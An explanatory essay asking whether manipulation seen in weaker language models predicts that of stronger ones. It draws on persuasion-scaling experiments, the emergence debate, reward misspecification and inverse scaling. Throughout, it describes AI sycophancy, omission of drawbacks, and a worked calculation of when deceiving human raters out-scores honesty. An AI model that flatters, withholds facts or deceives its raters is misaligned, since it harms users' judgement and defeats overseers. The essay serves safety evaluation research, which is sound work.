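# Do manipulation strategies found in weaker AI models predict those of stronger models?

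## What it would mean for a weaker model to predict a stronger one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe and do. Developers usually build these models in series, each more capable than the last, and test earlier ones partly to learn what later ones will be like. Whether such tests can predict manipulation depends on what they are meant to predict about it and for which stronger model.

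Suppose a developer has trained a small model to advise customers on savings accounts. In testing, the model tells customers their questions are shrewd, recommends the company's fixed-term account, and doesn't mention that early withdrawal costs three months' interest. The developer is about to train a bigger model for the same job with a hundred times as much computation. The bigger model might flatter customers and leave out important facts in the same way, or do so less often but more effectively. It might also do something that no small model did. The developer has to decide now whether to change the training, and most of the available evidence comes from the small model.

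### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing a person's reasoning, for instance by deceit or by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation that causes a false belief. These definitions follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), a team largely from Google DeepMind. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, but acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session. The savings adviser also mixes the two, since the interest rate it quotes is true.

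*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus definition of manipulation and described the possible definitions by how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Intent is hard to establish in language models, because it requires showing that the system plans around its effect on the person. The definition above doesn't require intent, so a model that has only absorbed the habits of sales copy can still manipulate.

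Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system may have an incentive to manipulate, meaning that manipulation would raise its reward in training, without acting on it, for example because it isn't capable enough. A small model and a large one may face the same incentive while only the large one can act on it, so good behaviour in the small model is weak evidence that the training setup is sound.

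A strategy is a recognisable way of influencing someone, honest or not, such as piling up facts, appealing to authority or hiding a drawback. Sycophancy, which is common in chatbots, means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. Both of the savings adviser's habits are familiar strategies. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery and sycophancy among the ways a model can build trust and rapport, and cherry-picking among the ways it can alter the setting in which a person chooses.

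The same team distinguishes the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. A customer who hears a slanted description of an account suffers the process harm even if she doesn't open it, because the adviser has interfered with her judgement. She suffers the outcome harm if she opens the account, needs the money early and pays the penalty. Honest persuasion can also lead to a harmful outcome. For example, good arguments might convince someone to serve a child a nutritious meal that contains an allergen nobody knew about.

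Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative strategies under given conditions, and efficacy is how much its messages change beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) used propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm, and found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy even within a single model.

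### What makes one model stronger than another

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review from February 2026, describes how developers make a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of text and other data over weeks or months. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

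The usual measure of a model's scale is effective compute, an estimate of the computation used in pre-training. In the stricter sense, the estimate also gives credit for better algorithms, so a method that reaches the same performance with half the computation counts as a doubling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a stylised estimate that effective compute in this sense grew about 22 billion-fold from 2014, with a factor of roughly 22,000 from better algorithms and about a million from more physical computation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which measured how far 19 models shifted the political opinions of UK adults, uses the term more loosely. Its figures for open models work out at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or word fragment) of training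 text, with no added credit for better methods.

Under either version, a tenfold increase in effective compute need not represent the same advance at the bottom of the range as at the top. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an algorithmic improvement that could cut the compute needed to train a tiny model by a factor of two and a huge model by a factor of ten. This may matter in practice, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale. *GATE* still keeps effective compute as a useful simplification, and most of the research on persuasion and scale has no better measure.

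One model can be stronger than another in several ways. It can be larger, with more parameters and more pre-training. It can be the same model trained further, either a later checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) or a version with more post-training. Or it can be a newer model, which probably differs from its predecessor in size, data and post-training at once, and outsiders can rarely tell which difference mattered.

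Different meanings of "stronger" can rank the same models differently, since a larger model can be less persuasive than a smaller one. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they took to be equal in scale. The earlier release moved opinions by 8.62 percentage points and the later one by 11.76. The later release also beat GPT-4.5, which moved opinions by 10.51 points, although they estimated that GPT-4.5 had more than five times the pre-training compute.

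Researchers can best isolate the effect of scale by comparing models of different sizes from one family, all given identical post-training. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. This comparison is therefore becoming less representative of how developers make models stronger.

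### Four things a weaker model might predict

The savings developer could be asking about any of four things.

One thing a weaker model might predict is which strategies will appear in a stronger one. The answer depends on what the testers look for. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. Their list doesn't include flattery or leaving out a drawback, so the savings adviser could score zero.

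A weaker model could also be used to predict a stronger model's propensity to manipulate, which Akbulut and colleagues calculate as the share of a model's replies that contain at least one manipulative cue. A rate measured when a model is instructed to manipulate need not hold when it is only given a sales target, or the reverse.

Then there is efficacy, usually expressed in percentage points against a control group. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. If those who talked to the model end at an average of 58 and those who had no persuasive conversation end at 50, the effect is 8 points. Such estimates come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the study, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information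 about the person they were talking to, persuasion rose by 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64: a small effect, but distinguishable from nothing. An interval that includes zero means that the study could not rule out there being no effect. It does not establish that there is none, and if the interval is wide the effect could still be large. (Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios instead, which compare the odds of an outcome with and without the model. A ratio of 1 means no difference.)

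The last is the ranking of several models from worst to best. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

To see how these can differ, suppose the developer has three post-training recipes, A, B and C, and applies each to a small model and then to a large one.

| Recipe | Small model: manipulative replies | Small model: effect on customers | Large model: manipulative replies | Large model: effect on customers |
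|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2 points | 12% | 5 points |
| B | 25% | 3 points | 8% | 9 points |
| C | 10% | 1 point | 3% | 6 points |

Suppose also that all six models flatter and omit drawbacks, and that the large model from recipe A also invents deadlines, which no small model does. Every strategy the developer found in the small models then carries over to the large ones, but the developer's list lacks invented deadlines. The rates of manipulation fall by about two thirds, though their order stays the same (a rank correlation of 1). The effects on customers rise in every case, and their order changes (a rank correlation of 0.5). A developer who chose recipe C because its small model was the least manipulative and the least effective would get the least manipulative large model, but not the least effective one.

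(Three models are also very few. Two unrelated rankings of three items match exactly one time in six, so a perfect rank correlation across a handful of models deserves less respect than it tends to get.)

Which of these matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing between recipes needs only the ranking. Building a filter that catches manipulative replies requires knowing the strategies, and estimating how much harm a release would do requires knowing both propensity and efficacy. Transfer, the degree to which a finding about one model also holds for another, therefore has to be measured separately for each of the four.

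Tests can also understate what a model can do, because elicitation, which means prompting or fine-tuning a model to show the most it can do, often falls short. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in an initial test, and 71% at the first attempt once other researchers had built better supporting software around it. They conclude that a test can establish that a model has an ability but gives little assurance that it lacks one. When an ability is reported as emergent, meaning that it was measured in stronger models but not in weaker ones, the weaker models sometimes had it too and testers failed to elicit it.

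### What an early warning needs

A finding in a small model is useful as a warning if it appears when danger is coming, is absent when it is not, and leaves time to act. Economists who try to predict banking crises have long worked with these requirements. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018), in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, show the trade-off between missed crises and false alarms using British data on how far credit, relative to national income, has risen above its long-run trend. An alarm set at 9 percentage points above trend would have sounded before both the 1991 and the 2007 crises, but it would also have given some false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but above 11.5 points the indicator misses 2007. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and the economists say nobody can state that with any precision.

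The savings developer would miss a warning if the small model behaved well but the large one manipulated users. A false alarm would occur if the developer spent months correcting flattery in the small model that would have disappeared in the large one anyway. Estimating how often false alarms happen requires cases in which the large model turned out not to manipulate. Research that starts from manipulative large models and then checks smaller related models for early signs can count missed warnings but not false alarms.

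A signal can correlate closely with a later ability without giving much advance warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their random starting point, and recorded when each became able to continue a repeated sequence. Two signals almost exactly predicted the order in which the models gained this ability, each with a rank correlation of 0.977. The first, the formation of an internal component that the ability builds on, came a median of 975 training steps ahead, about 15% of the run. The second, a fall in training error, came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. Howe then built an artificial language in which the internal component was useful for another purpose, and its formation gave a false alarm in all ten models that had no way of acquiring the ability. These are toy systems and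 the ability has nothing to do with persuasion, but flattery could plausibly give similar false alarms, because a model might pick it up from polite training text without any tendency to mislead.

Incremental testing means testing each model or checkpoint before building or releasing a somewhat stronger one. It appeals to developers because they can keep building as long as they find no problems, without first working out how dangerous a much stronger model would be. It could also let them catch a problem while it is still small and easy to fix.

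Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all relied on some form of this idea in their safety policies. It assumes that the milder behaviour comes before the dangerous one, and that the gap between them is wide compared with the distance between tests. Barnett and Thiergart describe how this fails if the gap is narrower than expected, or if some other factor produces both behaviours at once. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper of theirs, adds that the milder behaviour must be a prerequisite for the dangerous one, which can otherwise develop without it. Suppose models begin to omit drawbacks at one level of compute and begin to lie outright about fees at ten times that level. A developer who tests at every tripling of compute will get at least two chances to notice the omissions before the lying begins. The savings developer, whose next model uses a hundred times the compute of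 the last, may get none.

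## Theoretical reasons to expect gradual or sudden change

Testing once per hundredfold increase in compute is probably enough if manipulation changes slowly as models grow, but far too infrequent if it can change within a threefold increase. There are decent theoretical arguments for both. Most come from work on arithmetic, exam questions and simulated traffic, so they are useful for forming expectations but can't replace measurements of manipulation itself.

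### Smooth loss and a constant incentive

Pre-training reduces a model's loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the word that comes next. As compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) notes that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. The training text contains plenty of flattery, sales pitches and one-sided argument, and a model that gets slightly better at predicting such text should also get slightly better at producing it.

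This argument is weaker than it looks, because loss is an average over everything in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory in which models learn separate units of skill, each potentially all at once. These units appear in the text at very different frequencies, so their combined loss can fall smoothly even if any one skill, including a manipulative one, changes suddenly.

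A better argument concerns the incentive to manipulate. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, and raters are fallible. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward for a reply as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable the reply really is, s is a feature that raters reward although it has no real connection with acceptability, and α, between 0 and 1, is how well the ratings track what matters. Suppose the savings adviser can give a plain reply with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2, or a flattering one that omits the withdrawal penalty, with q = 0.7 and s = 1. If α is 0.9, the plain reply earns 0.83 and the flattering one 0.73. If α is 0.7, they earn 0.69 and 0.79, and training favours flattery.

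This formula does not include model size. The same ratings push small and large models in the same direction, so a developer who finds flattery in a small model learns something about the ratings that also applies to the next model. The case for sudden change depends largely on Carroll and colleagues' point that only the large model may be able to act on the incentive.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

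Wei and colleagues collected dozens of emergent abilities and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but the rise came at about 10²³ operations, so a forecaster could not have inferred one family's threshold from the other's.

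A negative result from a smaller model can mislead. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with roughly eight times the compute, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a test requires several digits to be right and gives no partial credit, the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even when accuracy on each digit improves steadily. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was smooth. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated many more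 test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps, and later work suggests that some occur. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied continuous measures to checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, and performance still improved only once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that on many tasks, models of the same size that differ only in their random starting point either succeed reliably or fail entirely, and that the chance of success rises with size. The average over many runs would look gradual, but a developer who trains one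 small model and one large one sees only a single result at each size.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not all of them, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps reflect real changes inside the model. An apparent jump in a pass-or-fail manipulation test should therefore count as weak evidence of a real change until someone reproduces it with a continuous measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, such as varying the prompts and separating easy cases from hard ones.

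Persuasion is harder to predict than arithmetic because the outcome depends on a person. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds. If a customer's resistance tends to give way all at once, smoothly improving messages could cause a sudden rise in the number of people who open the wrong account. This would be a real jump in harm, even though the model had changed smoothly.

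### A manipulation in ten steps

Some of the more worrying manipulations require several steps to succeed in a row. Suppose the savings adviser has to complete ten steps to sell a customer an unsuitable account, including finding out that the customer is anxious about money, bringing it up at the right moment, and deflecting a question about withdrawals. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the attempt, the manipulation succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

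| Chance of each step | Chance of all ten | Expected successes in 200 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 120 |

A developer who counts only completed manipulations will probably see none from the weakest of these models, since it would take about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The next model produces a handful, which might be mistaken for chance, and the one after that succeeds a third of the time. Success rates on the individual steps rose steadily throughout, but a forecaster can use that trend only if someone measured it.

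To do that, testers must know what the steps are, which is feasible for a familiar fraud but impossible for a strategy that nobody has thought of. They must also measure each step separately. If nine steps succeed 95% of the time and the tenth only 5%, the average step succeeds 86% of the time, which would suggest an overall success rate of 22%. The true rate is 3%, and it would jump to 60% if the model improved to 95% on the weak step. Even good measurements leave a wide margin of error, since a ten-step strategy succeeds 35% of the time if each step has a 90% success rate and 60% of the time if each has a 95% rate.

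The steps of a real conversation are not independent either. A customer who notices one evasion will be warier of the next, which makes the true curve steeper or flatter depending on how often the model gets a second chance. (Schaeffer and colleagues make the same simplification for digits and acknowledge that it is false.)

Measuring the steps should also help with ranking models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models trained on different collections of text ranked in the same order as billion-parameter models trained on the same collections. The small models gave the right order more often on benchmarks where the gaps between models were large relative to random fluctuation (a correlation of 0.79). Switching from accuracy to a continuous measure improved reliability on many benchmarks. The benchmarks tested knowledge, mathematics and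 code. Ranking is probably harder for long manipulations, where two models with success rates of 0.001 and 0.002 would be nearly impossible to put in order.

### Strategies that only a stronger model can carry out

The ten-step calculation assumes that a stronger model does the same thing as a weaker one, only better, but it might do something different. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine rewards, each an imperfect stand-in for a true objective, then trained neural networks on these rewards and scored the networks on the true objectives. In their main comparison, they varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

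In one traffic simulation, the true objective was short journeys and the flawed reward was high average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge onto a highway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Above a certain size, the networks stopped cars from merging at all. This raised average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but the cars on the slip road were stuck, and average journey time rose sharply. In the pandemic simulation, where the flawed reward ignored political backlash, larger networks imposed restrictions before there were many visible signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it would have been hard to defend to the public.

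Performance on the true objective fell as the networks grew for five of the nine flawed rewards, and the fall was sudden for four of those five. The fall was not sudden for insulin dosing, where larger networks gave patients more insulin, which raised costs. Performance did not fall for the other four rewards.

These results matter for manipulation because the behaviour changed abruptly as models grew, even though the incentive stayed the same. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the change, since journey time is continuous. Most of the flawed rewards correlated positively with the true objective, so they weren't obviously bad. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compared a network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network to expose misbehaviour. Each detector did little better than guessing on at least one of five tasks.

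Still, these were small networks in simulations built to study the problem. Four sudden changes out of nine show that behavior can shift at a threshold even when the incentive is constant, but they are weak evidence of how often this will happen with language models that talk to people.

In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), Steinhardt extended the argument to language models. He suggested that new behaviour often appears when a complicated method starts to work better than a simple one. For example, reasoning step by step before answering made small language models perform worse and helped only very large ones. Deception might appear in the same way, because a lie may get more reward than an honest answer if it is skilful but gets less if it is clumsy.

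In his worked example, human raters score replies from 1 to 7. A good honest reply gets 6. A deceptive reply gets 6.5 if it goes unnoticed and 1 if a rater catches it. If deception goes unnoticed with probability d, its average score is 6.5d + (1 − d), which is above 6 only when d exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A model that could fool raters 90% of the time would therefore score highest by staying honest, while one that could fool them 92% of the time would score highest by always deceiving them. A developer who tested the weaker model would find no deception, and the first model to deceive raters would already be very good at it.

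Steinhardt expected a less abrupt change in practice, because the chance of getting away with a lie varies from question to question and a model would begin with the questions where lying is safest. He also cited research in which exploitation of a learned reward grew smoothly with more training. He still thought deception could rise much faster than model size or data.

The success rate above which deception raises a model's expected score depends heavily on the penalty for being caught. If a deceptive reply scored 4 when caught, the threshold would be 80%. If a rater who saw through some flattery still gave the reply 5, the threshold for flattery would be 67%. So one would expect flattery and convenient omissions in fairly weak models and outright lies only in much stronger ones, and the rate of flattery and omissions might be of little use in predicting when lying will begin. Harsher penalties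 would postpone lying, but the first models to lie would then be more skilled at it.

Such thresholds may be less firm than the calculation implies, for two reasons. First, the calculation assumes that training finds whatever behavior scores best, but a model can learn that lying raises its score only if it sometimes lies during training. Second, thresholds depend on the training method. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on written instructions harmed models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, but another group soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design.

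### Trends that reverse

Even the direction of change can be hard to predict. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. One cause they identified was the imitation of undesirable patterns in the training text, which could apply to manipulation too. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on a version of PaLM trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As scale increased, performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six (U-shaped scaling), and improved throughout on one.

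Their tentative explanation is that these tasks contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easier one and get the wrong answer, and large models can ignore it. Sycophancy could plausibly follow this pattern. A small model advising a customer can't work out what she believes, so it can't echo her. A medium-sized model can work out her beliefs and echoes them. A large model might also recognise that she is mistaken and that its job includes correcting her. A developer who had tested only the small and medium-sized models would forecast that sycophancy keeps increasing with model size.

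The opposite reversal, in which models get better with scale and then worse, is more dangerous because tests on smaller models would be falsely reassuring. This happened on one of the contest's tasks, which gave models an instruction to ignore any later instructions, followed by another instruction. The prompt can matter as much as the model's size. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added a single worked example, performance on the four tasks where it had kept falling with scale became flat or U-shaped.

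Averages may also hide reversals. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, dipped and then climbed steadily. Averaged together, these trends can look like a long flat period followed by a jump. Researchers could split the results of a manipulation test in a similar way, for instance by how much the customer already knows about savings accounts.

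### What each view predicts

The two views make different predictions about each of the four things that a weaker model might reveal.

| | If change is gradual | If change is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | Weaker models already attempt the stronger model's strategies, though rarely or badly | Some strategies are missing from weaker models even after thorough elicitation |
| Propensity | Rates in closely spaced models follow a curve that also fits the next model up | Rates stay flat over several models and then shift, and flattery is a poor guide to lying |
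| Efficacy | Each tenfold increase in compute changes the effect by a similar amount | The effect jumps when a model can first carry out a new strategy |
| Ranking | Training recipes mostly keep their order, because it reflects their incentives | Recipes change places as they reach thresholds at different sizes |

If a trend reverses, a curve fitted to the smaller models will predict the wrong direction for the larger ones. Seeing a reversal requires at least three model sizes, and distinguishing it from noise requires more.

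A large difference between two models a hundredfold apart in compute is consistent with both gradual and sudden change. The most informative evidence would come from comparing models of closely spaced sizes within one family, using several random starting points and continuous measures. Without such comparisons, a good test is to forecast the stronger model's behavior from weaker models before anyone has examined the stronger one, then check whether the forecast was right.

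Both views could easily be right about different strategies. Gradual change seems more likely for flattery and selective argument, which are common in the training text and have minor consequences for a model when someone notices. Sudden change is more plausible for long or concealed deceptions, which work only when nearly every step succeeds. If so, studies of flattery and single persuasive messages will tend to support the gradual view even if more elaborate kinds of manipulation appear suddenly.

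## Experiments on people: does persuasive effect grow with model size?

Efficacy is the easiest of the four to compare across model sizes, because researchers can give many models the same task and measure how much each one changes people's opinions. The experiments so far suggest that efficacy grows gradually with size when post-training stays the same, and that a change in post-training can have a larger effect than a very large change in size. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), led most of the large studies, so their results are fairly easy to compare but share any weaknesses in the group's methods.

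### Single written messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 200 words, each arguing for one of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. The 25,982 American participants each read one of these messages, a message written by a human, or nothing, and then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are not public. The 22 open models all received the same general fine-tuning, so differences between them should mostly reflect size and pre-training.

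An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), gives the fitted curve, which amounts to

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln N − m)

where N is the number of parameters and m is the average of ln N across the models. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Doubling the size adds about 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.3.

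Returns diminish sharply on a curve like this. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and gaining the next 2.9 takes another 630 billion parameters. In the experiment, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. More flexible curves fitted the data no better, so there was no sign of a sudden jump in persuasiveness.

Larger models may have been more persuasive mainly because they did what the prompt asked. The researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated effect on readers, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the association between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length,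 readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

The largest models already scored 3 out of 3 on task completion, and the 2024 version concluded that an "imminent ceiling" was likely for single messages. The published version more cautiously calls task completion a "potential mediator" and says that further scaling may not add much. That caution seems right because the study didn't randomize task completion, so something else about the larger models could explain the result. The score also doesn't distinguish competent messages from brilliant ones, so better arguments could still persuade more people.

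Part of the slope comes from very small models failing at the task. That part does little to help a developer forecast how persuasion grows among models that can all write a coherent argument.

The slope also varied by issue, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around the average of 1.26. A tenfold increase in size would add 0.9 points for an issue one standard deviation below the average and 4.9 points for an issue one standard deviation above it. A developer who measured the trend on one issue and used it to predict the trend on another could be wrong by a factor of several.

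### Conversations

The larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, replaced the single message with a live conversation. It covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points more.

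The researchers then estimated how much persuasion increased with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Models included | Added effect per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row is the best available measurement of the effect of scale alone. Its models span a 5,000-fold range of compute, and each used at most about six times as much as the next smaller one. The fitted line rises by nearly 7 points over that range, and a flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line against the logarithm of compute. This is close to the experiment one would design to distinguish gradual from sudden change, and the results favour gradual change,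 at least for the average effect of short political conversations.

The third row is harder to interpret. Its interval includes zero, but it also just includes the slope of the open models, so taken alone it is consistent with no growth or with equally fast growth. A direct comparison of the two slopes found a difference of 1.39 points, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72, which suggests that the trend really is weaker or less visible among developers' own models. They are few, they cover a narrower range of compute, and each company trains its models differently after pre-training. (The researchers had planned the pooled analysis in advance but not this split.)

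Suppose the savings adviser's small model moves customers by 4 points. If the developer trains a new model with a hundred times the compute and the same post-training, the second row predicts an effect of about 7.7 points, assuming the slope for political opinions also holds for savings accounts. If the developer also changes the post-training, the curve is of very little help in predicting the new model's effect.

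### Two versions of GPT-4o

The two equal-scale releases of GPT-4o show how large that second change can be. In a direct comparison within one experiment, the March 2025 version beat the August 2024 version by 3.50 points. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply it by k, where

1.59 × log₁₀ k = 3.50

which gives k ≈ 160. The uncertainty in the slope matters a lot here: the two ends of its interval give about 44 and 1,900. Even the lowest of these is a very large increase in compute to match one round of post-training. The newer version's claims were also less accurate, with the share rated accurate falling by 12.5 points.

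We can also test the curve on the other leading models of the time, starting from the August version's 8.62 points and using the outside compute estimates that the study relied on.

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4o | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 8.62 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 9.80 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 10.35 | 9.05 |

The predictions are off by 0.7 to 3.1 points, which is tolerable for a rough estimate of a new model's persuasiveness. But they rank the three models in exactly the reverse order, so a regulator who used compute to decide which to test first would have started with the least persuasive. Three models are too few to conclude that scale is misleading in general, and the compute estimates could be wrong.

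### Training a small model to persuade

OpenAI presumably didn't train GPT-4o to change people's views on UK politics. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of training models for persuasion, using two methods.

The first was fine-tuning the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This had little effect (0.26 points, not statistically significant).

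The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had roughly 50 times the compute.

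Picking the best of several candidate replies helps most when the candidates vary in persuasiveness. Suppose their persuasiveness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model always picks the most persuasive one. The best of 12 would then beat the average by about 1.6 points, and the best of 20 by about 1.9. If the candidates varied half as much, both gains would halve. Replies from the developers' own models may be more uniform, which could explain why the method added only 0.63 points to those models, compared with 2.32 on average for the open models.

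A developer who tested the 8-billion-parameter model alone would have measured only two thirds of the effect it could have with a reward model selecting its responses well. The reward model added about as much as a 50-fold increase in compute, which adds 2.7 points on the overall curve. A small model with persuasion-specific training could therefore give a rough preview of how persuasive a much larger ordinary model will be, and developers who want an early warning should probably test a small model with that training.

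There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the gain did not carry over to stronger models, so a developer who added 3 points to a frontier model's score would have forecast far too high a score. Second, the reward model that chose among the small model's responses was a version of GPT-4o, a much stronger system, so the result does not show how persuasive the small model is on its own.

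It also weakens the assumption that small models matter only as a warning about stronger ones. Someone with a modest budget and access to such a reward model could run a system as persuasive as a recent frontier model, without any safeguards the frontier developer had added.

### Comparing newer frontier models

Later experiments tested whether newer and more capable models persuade more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The experiments measured the change in the share of people who supported a position, so their figures are not comparable with the average ratings above.

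In an August 2025 experiment on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 20.9, GPT-4.1 by 19.0 and Grok 4 by 18.8. A campaign-style video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. In November, the average increases across this issue and the minimum wage were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4.

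General capability doesn't explain this order. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Grok 4 still came last in November. Gemini 3 came third, although in one outside evaluation it showed the largest jump in general performance in more than half a year.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They compare their results with their own earlier experiment, in which an older Claude model did no better than campaign advertisements. It is reasonable to infer from this that newer models persuade more than older ones. But the newer models also differ in post-training, which, given the GPT-4o result, is at least as good an explanation as capability. Comparing the August and November experiments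 doesn't show which explanation is right either, because the chatbots argued for a fixed position in August and against each participant's existing view in November.

The same data allow a rough test of whether an older model's rank predicts its successor's. On immigration, the rank correlation between the four companies' August and November orders was 0.8. On the minimum wage it was 0.4, because GPT-4.1 had ranked last and GPT-5 ranked second. With only four companies, a correlation of 0.8 or higher would occur by chance one time in six, and Grok 4 was the same model both times. Claude ranked first in every case, so there is some continuity, but too little to support a forecast.

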